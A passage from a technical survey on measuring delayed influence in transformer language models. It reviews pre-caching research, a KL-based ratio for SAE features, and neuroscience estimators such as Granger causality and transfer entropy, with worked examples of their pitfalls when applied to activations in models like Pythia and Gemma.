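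The gap grew with model size across Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These tests started from normally trained models, which may have kept some of their pre-caching during myopic training, so the true gaps could be larger.

Pre-caching also seems to matter for computation at filler tokens. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers padded with zeros. For two five-digit numbers, the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% when the padded length rose from five digits to ten. The normal model's accuracy rose to 99% with the longer padding.

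### The cost of preparing for later tokens

In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested whether predicting the next token and storing information for later interfere with each other. They added an extra position after every token, where the model makes its prediction. The model discards the keys and values from each extra position after 64 tokens but keeps those from ordinary tokens in the cache.

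This design lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.68 billion. Part of the gain came from the additional computation. A control model had the same extra positions but used them for both prediction and long-term storage. The separated model's loss was only 0.019 to 0.021 lower than the control's, with no clear trend across sizes. This is close to the difference of 0.02 that Wu and colleagues estimated by a different method. The two roles appear to compete, but the effect on the loss is small at these sizes.

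### Three parts of the training signal

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so it may compute a feature at one position only because it learned that feature for use at another.

For a chosen state h(l, t), they split the gradient of the loss into three parts:

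| Part | Path of the gradient | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Through h(l, t), from the loss at position t | Features that help to predict the next token |
| Pre-cached | Through h(l, t), from losses at later positions | Features that later positions can use |
| Shared | Along all paths that avoid h(l, t) | Computation that is useful elsewhere |

Rofin and colleagues separate the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient by computing it again with h(l, t) treated as a constant. This second gradient is the shared part. Subtracting it from the full gradient gives the direct part for the loss at t and the pre-cached part for losses at later positions. The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient.

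They then measured how much each part contributed to a feature in small models. A linear probe on the finished model supplied the feature's direction w. They repeated the training with the same random seed and data order, and tracked the mismatch

> R = ½ [ w·h(l, t) − w·h\*(l, t) ]²

where h\* is the state in the finished model. At each step, they estimated how much each part of the update reduced R, and added up the results over the whole training run.

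One test used a six-layer model trained on legal moves in the board game Othello. Some pieces affect which moves are legal next, and others do not. These are the 95% intervals for each part's contribution to representing them:

| Part | Pieces that affect the next legal moves | Other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

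The direct part did not detectably help the model represent pieces irrelevant to the next move, but the other two parts did. The shared part is especially relevant to probing because it can produce a feature that a probe finds at a position where the model does not use it, either immediately or later.

Rofin and colleagues also trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss was 3.29 with gradients blocked between positions and 2.53 without blocking. Probes could identify parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well in both models, so these features did not depend on pre-caching. In the middle layers, the pre-cached part contributed more than the direct part to representing a token's position in the original story.

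The gap of 0.76 is over six times the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found with GPT-2, but the two experiments blocked different gradients. Wu and colleagues blocked them at the past states, so later losses still trained the matrices that turn those states into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked them after the keys and values, so later losses could not train these matrices on past positions either. Their models may have performed worse partly because they did not learn to make past states readable. The models and texts also differed, so the larger gap is not evidence of six times as much pre-caching.

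### The ratio Q(w)

Repeating the training of a large model is too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues derived an estimate that needs only the finished model. They remove a feature w from the state at position t and compare the model's predictions on fixed text with and without it. If KL(0) is the change in the prediction of the next token and KL(k) is the change at lag k, then

> Q(w) = [ KL(1) + KL(2) + … ] / KL(0)

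A ratio of 3 means that the summed effect on later predictions is three times the effect on the next token.

The derivation links this ratio to the training signal. As in attribution patching, multiplying the change in the state by a loss's gradient approximates how much removing the feature raises that loss. The same gradient determines how strongly training on that loss would restore the feature, and the remaining factors cancel in the ratio. If the model's probabilities match those of the data, the expected rise in loss equals the KL divergence. Q(w) therefore approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the finished model. It does not show which part originally produced the feature.

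Rofin and colleagues calculated Q(w) for SAE features in layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they chose texts where it was highly active, set it to zero at its most active token, and measured the effect over a window of ten later tokens. They averaged the ratio over texts and excluded features with very small effects, leaving 14,565 of 16,384.

The ratios ranged from 0.002 to 13,710.8. The lowest belonged to a feature for references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages, and the highest to one for class and method definitions in code. Features related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure were more common at both extremes. The standard deviation of the log ratios was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the others, or factors of about 5.1 and 3.4. Another language model sorted the features by their automatically generated descriptions, so some labels may be wrong.

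They also tested whether features with high ratios are the most useful for predicting later tokens. They trained linear maps from the layer-15 state to tokens up to five positions ahead and measured how closely each feature aligned with the directions these maps used most. The correlation between this alignment and Q(w) was negative for every map. Rofin and colleagues regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, because the features that best predict later tokens tend to be those that mainly affect the next one.

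The result shows that decodability and a high Q(w) are different properties. The most predictive features may still have substantial delayed influence, because a feature with large effects on both the next token and later ones can have a low Q(w).

### What the ratio hides

Very different effects can produce misleading ratios, as in these invented examples:

| Feature | Effect on the next token | Summed effect on later tokens | Q(w) |
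|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 500 |

Feature C has by far the highest ratio but the smallest delayed effect. The largest ratio in Gemma 2 would require a next-token effect of only about 0.00007 even if the summed later effect were 1.

Such small denominators may be common in code, where syntax often makes the next token almost certain. Removing a feature then cannot change that prediction much, however much it affects later ones. This could explain some of the high ratios without any special role for pre-caching. Averaging ratios over texts makes the problem worse. If nine texts give a ratio of 1 and the tenth gives 10,000, the average is about 1,001. Dividing the average later effect by the average next-token effect would be more stable.

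Q(w) also depends on how much text follows the source. If a feature's effect at every later token is a tenth of its effect on the next one, the ratio is 1 over ten later tokens and 10 over a hundred. Ratios from windows of different lengths are therefore not comparable, and the Gemma 2 results do not measure influence beyond the ten-token window. Like the average in the Jacobian lens, the sum combines the effects at different lags. Plotting each KL(k) would give a lag curve from the same measurements.

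Monea and colleagues do keep the lags separate in a related ratio for gradients:

> r(k) = ‖ ∂ℓ(t + k)/∂θ(t) ‖ / ‖ ∂ℓ(t)/∂θ(t) ‖

They averaged the ratio over 8,000 examples for lags of up to 512 tokens. At the ordinary tokens, it was higher in their separated model than in a standard transformer at every lag. The ratio measures how strongly later losses shape the computation at a position during training, not how much a particular state affects a later prediction.

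## Granger causality, transfer entropy and related estimators

Neuroscientists often record the activity of many brain areas without being able to change it. To estimate which areas influence which others, and after what delay, they apply statistics called lagged estimators to the recorded time series. Like a probe, a lagged estimator relies on prediction, but it also requires the source's past to improve the prediction of the target beyond what the target's own past provides.

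### Granger's two regressions

The economist Clive Granger turned this idea into a statistical test in the 1960s. Let x be the source series and y the target. The analyst fits two autoregressive models, which predict a series from earlier values:

> y(t) = c + Σ aᵢ y(t − i) + ε(t)
>
> y(t) = c′ + Σ a′ᵢ y(t − i) + Σ bᵢ x(t − i) + ε′(t)

The sums run over a chosen number of lags. The standard measure, as set out by Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, is the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances:

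> F(x → y) = ln[ var(ε) / var(ε′) ]

F is zero if the past of x does not improve the prediction. To control for a third series z, the analyst includes the past of z in both models.

For example, suppose y(t) = 0.5 y(t − 1) + 0.8 x(t − 1) + e(t), where x and e are independent random numbers with a variance of 1. A model without x cannot predict 0.8x or e, so its error variance is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64. Adding x lowers this to 1, and F is ln 1.64, or 0.49. Raising x by 1 raises y by 0.8 one step later. F does not estimate this effect, as some changes to the system show:

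| System | F | Effect on y after 1 step | Effect on y after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Variance of e is 4 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Variance of x is 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| y keeps 0.9 of its last value instead of 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

F measures how much of the target's unpredictability the source accounts for in the recorded data. A source that hardly varies has a low F, even if changing it would have a large effect.

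Correlation between the series also lowers F. If the past of y predicts x(t − 1) with a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance of x is new information, and F in the original system would fall from 0.49 to 0.11. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) analyses this effect.

### Transfer entropy

Granger's models are linear. Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure that makes no assumption about the form of the relationship. Transfer entropy is the information that the source's past provides about the target's next value, given the target's own past:

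> T(x → y) = I( y(t) ; past of x | past of y )

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the average of

> log [ p( y(t) | past of y, past of x ) / p( y(t) | past of y ) ]

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

Barnett and colleagues proved that the two measures are equivalent when all the variables are jointly Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian variable, given some predictors, is ½ ln(2πe × the variance they leave unexplained). Transfer entropy is the difference between two such entropies, so the constants cancel:

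> T(x → y) = ½ ln[ var(ε) / var(ε′) ] = ½ F(x → y)

In the original example, T is 0.25 in natural units, or 0.36 bits.

For other distributions, transfer entropy can detect influence that a linear model misses. If y(t) = x(t − 1)² + e(t) and x is symmetric around zero, a linear regression finds no relationship, but knowing x still reduces the uncertainty about y. However, the analyst has to estimate probabilities from limited data. Barnett and colleagues note that dividing the values into bins often gives the wrong answer, and that better techniques rely on their own assumptions. They also knew of no general formula for the statistical significance of a transfer entropy estimate, whereas one exists for F in long series.

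Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a chain of 100 chaotic systems in which each one influenced only its neighbour on the right. Transfer entropy to the left was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. Time-delayed mutual information was often positive in both directions, because neighbours had a common history. In recordings from a sleeping patient with apnoea, transfer entropy was higher from heart rate to breathing than the other way round. Schreiber cautioned that both signals might be responding to something else.

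### Estimating the delay

To estimate how long an influence takes, the analyst can compute transfer entropy for a range of lags u and look for the maximum. Wibral, Pampu and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring Information-Transfer Delays*, use

> T(u) = I( y(t) ; x(t − u) | y(t − 1) )

where x(t − u) and y(t − 1) may each stand for a short stretch of values ending at that time. If u is shorter than the true delay, the influence of x(t − u) has not yet arrived. If u is longer, the influence has already arrived and is part of the target's past. Wibral and colleagues proved that T(u) is highest at the true delay, even if y also influences x. The proof assumes that the analyst observes both systems without noise and that no influence takes an indirect route through a third one.

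An older version conditioned on y(t − u) instead of y(t − 1), so it did not account for what the target's most recent values could predict. This can inflate the estimate by a different amount at each lag. Wibral and colleagues compared the two versions on a pair of chaotic systems that influenced each other with delays of 45 and 75 samples. The new version estimated both delays to within one sample, while the old one got both wrong. Which direction seemed stronger also depended on the lag, switching at about 65 samples.

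*Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects* similarly found that transfer entropy in recordings from ferrets varied strongly with the assumed delay, so using one delay for both directions could make the apparent dominant direction meaningless.

A peak can also appear where there is no causal influence. Wibral and colleagues simulated a source that fed its own output back to itself after 75 samples and influenced a target after 45. The target seemed to influence the source because it received a copy of the signal 30 samples before that signal returned to the source. The analysis produced this false result because it used too short a stretch of past values to cover the feedback.

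The curve of T(u) differs from a lag curve measured by intervention because it shows when new information arrives, not how long its effect lasts. In the system where y keeps 0.9 of its last value, raising x by 1 still changes y by 0.58 after four steps, but T(4) is exactly zero because y(t − 1) already contains everything that x(t − 4) contributes. Several delays can also interfere with each other. When Wibral and colleagues simulated influence at delays of 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 samples, the curve had peaks near the first four but none at 35, probably because most of that information had already arrived at the shorter delays.

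### PCMCI, convergent cross mapping and dynamic causal modelling

PCMCI is a method for finding links among many time series. For each target, it begins with every series at every lag as a possible cause. It removes a candidate if it is independent of the target given some of the other candidates. It then tests each possible link again, conditioning on the remaining causes of both the target and the source. This produces a network with a lag for every link.

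Conditioning on the source's past can affect the estimated lag. Wibral and colleagues tested momentary information transfer, an earlier measure that uses this conditioning, on a source with memory. When the source was nearly predictable from its own past, the measure indicated a lag of two steps instead of the true lag of one.

Convergent cross mapping is for deterministic systems, where the past of the target y may already contain all the information about the source x. Adding the past of x may then not improve the prediction of y, so a Granger test can miss the influence. If x influences y, the history of y should contain traces of x, so the analyst tries to reconstruct the source from the target. The method finds earlier moments when the recent values of y were similar to the present ones, and averages the values of x at those moments. If the reconstruction becomes more accurate as the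 series gets longer, this is evidence that x influences y.

Dynamic causal modelling starts from equations for how hidden activity in each brain area changes and how that activity produces the measurements:

> dz/dt = f(z, u, θ)
>
> measurement = g(z) + noise

Here z is the hidden activity, u is a known input such as a picture shown to the patient, and θ includes the strength of each connection. The analyst fits several models with different connections and compares how well they explain the data, with a penalty for complexity.

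| Method | Main assumptions | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| PCMCI | No unmeasured common drivers, stable relationships over time, no exact cancellation between paths; in its basic form, no influence within one time step | A driver is missing, or the independence test is unsuitable for the data |
| Convergent cross mapping | Mostly deterministic dynamics with few dimensions, and long series | Strong influence makes the target follow the source so closely that both directions seem causal |
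| Dynamic causal modelling | One of the candidate models is close to the real mechanism | All the candidates leave out an important area or connection |

In *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018) consider dynamic causal modelling suitable for testing a small set of well-motivated hypotheses, and Granger causality better for exploration.

### Stimulation experiments

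An experimenter who can stimulate the brain does not have to infer influence from recordings alone. For example, researchers can send many brief pulses through one of the electrodes implanted in some epilepsy patients before surgery, and average the responses recorded at the others. Because the researchers choose when to send each pulse, its timing does not depend on a common driver in the brain. Plotting the average response against the time since the pulse gives a lag curve similar to the one activation patching gives in a transformer.

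Stimulation experiments and lagged estimators measure different things. Stimulating an area can reveal its influence even if it was inactive in the recordings, in which case F would be close to zero. But a pulse makes many neurons fire together, which may never happen naturally, and it can travel backwards along nerve fibres. A strong response therefore does not show how much the area contributes to normal activity. The response also includes influence relayed through other areas, unless the researchers block those areas.

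Barnett and colleagues wrote in their 2009 paper that only perturbing a system can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

### Missing drivers, noise and sampling

Granger's original definition compares predictions made with and without the source's past, given all other relevant information in the world. Real analyses include only the recorded series. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) explains that two series with a common driver can therefore show Granger causality even if manipulating one would not change the other.

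Suppose a random signal z reaches x after two steps and y after five, with added noise of the same variance as z in each case. The past of x then helps to predict y at a lag of three steps, although x has no influence on y. The result depends on how well the analyst has measured z:

| What the analyst knows about z | F(x → y) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 |
| A recording with as much noise as signal | 0.12 |
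| The exact values | 0 |

Conditioning on a noisy or incomplete record of the driver removes only part of the false influence. The estimated three-step delay may also look convincing because it reflects a real difference in arrival times. *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions* notes that even a spurious interaction can have a meaningful delay, and uses delays to help distinguish direct from indirect links.

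*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) shows that transfer entropy without suitable conditioning produces many false links in tree-shaped networks. Known outside inputs are easier to handle. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) includes them in the regression and estimates their lagged effects separately from influence within the system.

Slow sampling can hide a real influence. In the original example with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8, F is 0.49 when the analyst records every step. It falls to 0.08 with every second step and to less than 0.005 with every fourth.

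Measurement noise can make influence appear to run in the wrong direction. Suppose x changes slowly and y is a delayed copy of it. If the recording of x is noisy and the recording of y is clean, the past of y improves the prediction of x, so y seems to influence x. *Granger causality revisited* reports that measurement noise can make several versions of Granger causality unreliable, and addresses this by first fitting a dynamic causal model.

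A common check is to repeat the analysis with time reversed. If x influences y, F(x → y) should be higher in the original data than in the reversed data. *Context-dependent modulations of subthalamo-cortical synchronization during rapid reversals of movement direction* applies this check to recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. The check can expose some false results, but it cannot rule out a shared driver that reaches x before y, because x would still consistently precede y.

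### The dispute over bias and interpretation

In 2017, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon published *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective*, an influential critique of John Geweke's version of Granger causality, which can measure influence at each frequency of a brain rhythm. Stokes had already set out the main arguments in his doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*. He showed that fitting the two regressions separately gives estimates with a large bias or a large variance, and can produce false peaks and even negative values at some frequencies.

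The problem arises because the smaller model leaves out a series. Even if a few lags are enough to describe the full system, describing the remaining series may take infinitely many. Using too few biases the estimate, and using many makes it noisy.

*On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality* (Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues, 2017) repeated Stokes and Purdon's simulation, in which node 1 influences node 2 and node 2 influences node 3. Separate regressions again gave biased estimates with 3 lags and very variable ones with 20. Faes and colleagues then fitted a single state-space model, which describes the series through hidden variables, and derived the smaller model from it mathematically. The resulting estimates closely followed the true values and were near zero where there was no influence.

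Barnett, Barrett and Seth (*Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, 2017) obtained the same improvement in 10,000 simulated recordings and pointed out that solutions had existed before the critique. Stokes and Purdon (*In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, 2017) accepted that a single model solves the problem. They added that many analysts still used separate fits, so published results may contain the error.

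The disagreement about interpretation remained. Stokes and Purdon had shown that Granger causality does not depend on the receiver's own dynamics. In a second simulation, which Faes and colleagues also repeated, the source oscillated at 50 Hz and the receiver at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. Its value was identical in all three cases, although the receiver's activity differed greatly. Stokes and Purdon considered this a serious defect because neuroscientists usually want to explain the receiver's observed activity.

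Faes and colleagues found the independence reasonable. They used a related measure, directed coherence, which gives the share of the receiver's power at each frequency that comes from the source. Multiplying it by the receiver's total power shows how much of the observed rhythm the source explains. Barnett and colleagues replied that Granger causality measures directed information flow, not mechanism. Stokes and Purdon doubted that researchers would distinguish the two in practice.

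The objection is sound for measuring delayed influence. When y keeps 0.9 of its last value instead of 0.5, the effect of x after four steps is almost six times as large, but F stays at 0.49. A better estimator cannot fix this, because the true value of F is the same in both systems.

### Information transfer and causal effect

*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) gives an example of the difference between information transfer and causal effect. Two series alternate between 0 and 1 and always have opposite values. In one system, each series copies the other's last value. In the second, each series flips its own last value and is unaffected by the other. Both systems produce the same data, so no statistic calculated from the data can distinguish them. Transfer entropy is zero in both because each series is fully predictable from its own past.

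To tell the systems apart, Ay and Polani define information flow by intervention. They set the source to different values while holding a chosen set of other variables s fixed, and measure how much the target's distribution depends on the source. For a source a and a target b, the flow is the average of

> log [ p( b | do(a), do(s) ) / Σ p( a′ | do(s) ) p( b | do(a′), do(s) ) ]

with the sum over all possible source values a′. The flow between the alternating series is 1 bit when they copy each other and 0 when they do not.

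The same distinction applies to one of Schreiber's results, in which the systems in his chain settled into a regular alternation at one coupling strength and transfer entropy fell to zero. He counted this as a success because no new information was passing between them. But each system still took its neighbour's value as an input, so changing that value could have changed what followed.

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the measures in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They measured the influence of the left neighbour:

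| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the cell's last 16 values | 0.080 |
| The same, also given the right neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, given the cell's last value and the right neighbour | 0.521 |
| Information flow by intervention | 0.523 |

The cellular automaton's rule produces a repeating background crossed by moving patterns called gliders. In the background, a cell's last 16 values predict the next one almost perfectly, so transfer entropy is close to zero. Changing a neighbour would still change the cell, so information flow is high there. Transfer entropy with a long history is high at the gliders, because they interrupt the predictable pattern.

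Conditioning on more of the target's past therefore does not always improve the estimate of causal effect. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend conditioning only on the past values that directly influence the target, together with all its other direct causes. This brought the estimate within 0.002 bits of the information flow, but they already knew which cells were the direct causes, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out. The data must also contain the relevant combinations of values. If a short circuit starts a fire only near flammable material, and the records include no short circuits near flammable material, transfer entropy cannot detect that short circuits can cause fires.

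*Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) raised a different objection, about influence that depends on two sources together. Suppose x and y are independent random bits, and z is 1 exactly when the last values of x and y differ. Transfer entropy from x to z is zero, as it is from y to z, because neither source alone helps to predict z. Yet changing x while y stays the same always changes z. Conditioning on the other source gives each a transfer entropy of 1 bit, although z contains only 1 bit. Conditioning removes information that the two sources share, but adds information available only from both together.

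James and colleagues conclude that transfer entropy can both miss influence and overstate information flow. The first problem matters more for finding causes, because a search over pairs of series would miss both sources of z. The 1 bit is an overstatement under their definition, which counts information as flow only if it comes from one source alone. But it is a reasonable measure of the effect of changing x, since x fully determines z once y is fixed.

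*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) argues that transfer entropy and Ay and Polani's information flow both give unsuitable answers even in some networks with three or fewer nodes. It proposes measuring the strength of a connection by corrupting the signal that passes along it and calculating the KL divergence between the system's original and new distributions. This method resembles path patching with an unrelated input, and both require either an intervention or a correct causal model of the system.

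## Applying lagged estimators to transformer activations

Unlike a neuroscientist, an analyst of an open transformer can record every activation exactly and already knows which states could affect which others. But lagged estimators need time series, so the analyst must first choose what to treat as time, which activation values form the series, and which variables to condition on.

### Time, units and conditioning

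Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes three kinds of time in a language model: the layers of a single pass, the steps of training and the tokens of a text. In a finished model the weights no longer change, which leaves tokens and layers. They produce very different series:

| | Token position as time | Layer depth as time |
|---|---|---|
| What the series follows | One layer, from token to token | One position, from layer to layer |
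| Length | As many steps as the text has tokens | 6 to about 100 steps |
| Weights | The same at every step | Different at every step |
| Unit of the lag | Tokens | Layers |
| Drivers that are easy to leave out | States in lower layers | States at other positions |

Lagged estimators can be applied to single dimensions of the residual stream, SAE features or whole attention heads. A head's output is a vector, so analysts often reduce it to one number, such as its length. Two outputs of equal length that point in opposite directions then look identical, although they may have opposite effects on later layers.

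Choosing what to condition on is harder. A transformer's states are a deterministic function of its input, so the probabilities in an estimator describe how the states vary from text to text. Conditioning on every token up to the reading position determines all the states, so the transfer entropy between any two of them is zero. But if the analyst conditions only on the target's past, any other earlier state could be driving both the source and the target.

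### A lagged model of features in Pythia-160M

The most direct application treats token position as time. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, describe the activations of one layer as a linear mixture of features z, which follow

> zᵢ(t) = Σ B(i, j, k) zⱼ(t − k) + Σ M(i, j) zⱼ(t) + εᵢ(t)

The first sum runs over all features j and lags k. B(i, j, k) is the coefficient from feature j to feature i after k tokens, M(i, j) links features j and i at the same token, and ε is noise that is independent across features and tokens. This is Granger's larger regression for thousands of series at once, except that it adds M and the method also has to learn the features.

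An encoder turns each activation into features, and a decoder turns the features back into an activation. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, the size of the noise, and a penalty that pushes most entries of B and M towards zero. Song and colleagues had to switch off the random shuffling in the standard SAE training code because it destroys token order.

They proved that data from such a process determine the features and their links, up to the order and scale of the features. The proof requires, among other things, that links are sparse and that linked features do not share exactly the same delayed causes. In simulations with up to 1,024 features, the recovered features had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 features. These guarantees apply to data that the equation generates, but in a transformer, one lower-layer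 state can feed many features at many positions, so the noise terms may not be independent.

Song and colleagues then fitted the model to one layer of Pythia-160M, using 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. They used lags of up to 20 tokens and, in the main examples, 3,072 features. They tested whether the method finds known patterns in legal documents, where "APPEALS" typically precedes "AFFIRMED", and similar patterns in XML files and emails. For each pattern, they identified the pair of features that responded to it and divided the pair's coefficient by the standard deviation of all entries in the matrix. The baseline was an ordinary SAE followed by a regression.

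| Text | Song and colleagues' model | SAE and regression |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 19.95 | 0.54 |
| XML | 8.63 | 0.94 |
| Email | 2.66 | 0.74 |

An appendix gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 20.02 versus 2.39 for an unspecified text. In both sets of figures, the known pattern stands out much more clearly in the new model.

However, the score depends on the rest of the matrix as well as on the link. A coefficient of 0.2 scores 20 if the standard deviation of the entries is 0.01, but only 0.5 if it is 0.4. Song and colleagues penalized non-zero entries in their own model and do not mention doing so for the baseline, so the penalty may explain some of the difference.

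The scores also don't show the delay. For each pair of features, Song and colleagues kept only the largest coefficient across the 20 lags (max-pooling), so a link at lag 1 looks the same as a link at lag 20 or at all 20 lags. The maximum is also biased upwards. If the true coefficients are all zero and the 20 estimates have independent errors, the largest estimate is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. A preliminary run with lags of up to 100 grouped the links into bins of 10, 20 or 50 tokens, which preserves a rough delay, but plotting the coefficient for each lag would preserve all the delay information.

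One of the strongest links, with a coefficient of 0.81, ran from adjectives of nationality, such as "Japanese", to the nouns that follow them, such as "brands". All 20 lags contributed consistently. This is surprising for a grammatical link, since the noun usually comes within a token or two of the adjective. A passage that mentions many nationalities would better explain the contributions from longer lags.

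Song and colleagues call these links causal, but they did not test any of them by intervention. Their "steering vectors" experiment only checked whether word pairs such as "king" and "queen" changed the features in a consistent direction. They also ran a variant for Gemma 2 2B on 5 million tokens, using 2,034 features from an existing SAE. They found links such as one from function definitions to variable definitions, but again did not change any activations.

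### Links within a layer

The architecture shows, without an intervention, that the true effect behind each of these lagged coefficients is zero. On fixed text, a state can affect later positions only in higher layers. Pythia-160M was run on existing Pile documents rather than text it generated, so changing a feature in the chosen layer would not change that layer at any later token. The true effects behind the coefficients in M are also zero, because two features of one activation vector are parts of the same state and neither is an input to the other.

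The coefficients must therefore reflect earlier causes that the two states share. One is the text itself: courts write "APPEALS" near the start of a decision and "AFFIRMED" later, so features for these words would be correlated even in a model without attention. Another is a state in a lower layer, which can affect the source at the same position and, through attention, the target at a later one. Song and colleagues observe that strongly linked features tend to be active on very similar prompts, as they would be if they shared a cause.

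A same-layer coefficient can still be a useful clue, because the source may resemble a lower-layer state that the later position reads. Statistics alone can hardly distinguish these two states. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (Kayal and Dashti, 2026) fitted one linear map to all the layer-to-layer steps of Qwen2.5-3B for each of 57 school and university subjects. Across most of the middle layers, the map explained about 99% of the variance in the next state. Moving the source down a layer might therefore barely change a lagged coefficient, even though the effect of an intervention could go from exactly zero to large.

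Analysts can measure how much the text contributes to lagged coefficients by also estimating them in the embedding row, where each state depends only on its own token. Any lagged coefficient there comes from word order and repetition. If the link from "APPEALS" to "AFFIRMED" is as strong in that row as in the chosen layer, the link is not evidence of anything the model computes.

In free generation, an activation can influence the same layer at a later position, because it can change a token that the model then reads. Conditioning on the generated tokens should remove this route and so rule out same-layer influence, as on fixed text.

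### A relay that copies its source exactly

Placing the source in a lower layer than the target makes influence possible, but the estimator may still miss it. In the earlier toy example, the relay is b = 0.5a and the output is y = 0.4a + 0.6b. Anyone who knows b also knows a, which is 2b. Conditional on b, the source therefore adds no information about y:

> I(a; y | b) = 0

Yet raising a by 1 while holding b fixed raises y by 0.4. A regression cannot find this effect either. Because b equals 0.5a in every text, any coefficients p for a and q for b fit the data perfectly if p + 0.5q = 0.7, however much data is collected. The true pair, 0.4 and 0.6, fits no better than 0.7 and 0, which would mean no relay, or 0 and 1.4, which would mean no direct read.

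The estimator starts to detect the direct effect only when b varies for other reasons. Suppose that a has a variance of 1, that b contains independent noise, and that y contains independent noise with a variance of 0.01, all Gaussian:

| Variance of the noise in b | Information a adds about y, given b | Direct effect of a on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 bits | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 bits | 0.4 |
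| 0.25 | 1.58 bits | 0.4 |

The source's influence appears weaker when the relay copies the source more closely. This is a serious problem in transformers because attention heads and the residual stream both produce near-copies of earlier states. An experimenter can avoid it by setting the source and the relay separately, to a combination of values that never occurs in the data.

### A common driver that leaves half a bit

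Conditioning on too little causes the opposite error. Suppose now that b = 0.5a + n and y = 0.7a, where a and the noise n are Gaussian with variances of 1 and 0.25, respectively. Changing b has no effect on y, which depends only on a.

The variance of b is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and its covariance with a is also 0.5. The squared correlation is therefore 0.5² / (1 × 0.5) = 0.5. It is the same between b and y, because y is a multiple of a. For Gaussian variables, this gives

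> I(b; y) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.5) = 0.5 bits

If b comes before y, as in the toy example, this looks like delayed influence at a lag of 4 tokens.

Conditioning on an exact record of the driver a would remove all 0.5 bits, but SAE features record it imperfectly because an SAE leaves part of every activation unexplained. Conditioning on the full residual stream instead would capture the driver exactly, but it would also add many near-copies of the source, which can hide real effects, as in the previous example.

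### Features that persist for many tokens

A topic or style that continues through a passage is a shared cause of many activations. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured how similar a layer's activations remain along a text, using an autocorrelation defined as the average dot product between standardized activations a given number of tokens apart. In five open models with up to 9 billion parameters, the sum of this autocorrelation over all lags increased with depth. The number of consecutive tokens for which a typical SAE feature stayed active also increased with depth, but it levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers.

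Frequent features stay active for longer by chance. To control for this, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the positions within each text. Persistence then hardly grew with depth, so frequency alone does not explain the growth in the original texts.

To find the cause of the autocorrelation, they trained a small transformer on artificial sentences in which each hidden variable governs a stretch of tokens. Later layers represented variables that govern longer stretches, and often represented the same variable at every position in the stretch. In layer 4, these repeated representations accounted for 55–95% of the autocorrelation. They can arise without the layer-4 state at one token affecting the layer-4 state at the next, because each position can compute the variable from lower layers.

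Cagnetta and Acevedo also took long stretches in which a feature stayed active and deleted the feature's direction from the activations at every token but the last. The autocorrelation with the last token fell by 3.0–13.3%, depending on the model and text, compared with at most 0.7% for a feature that was active but did not persist. The calculation left the activation at the last token unchanged, so it shows which features contribute to the correlation but does not test whether earlier states affect later ones. Cagnetta and Acevedo write that there is no prior reason to expect correlations in a transformer to predict its response to a perturbation, and they propose testing whether they do.

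*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compared natural documents with sequences of sentences from different documents. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, after a feature activated, the signal along its direction faded more slowly in the natural documents. Earlier feature activations from the natural documents also helped to reconstruct later states, but those from the mixed sequences did not. The persistence therefore depends on the topic of the whole document as well as on the sentence.

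Luo and colleagues then built an SAE that learns a separate timescale for each feature:

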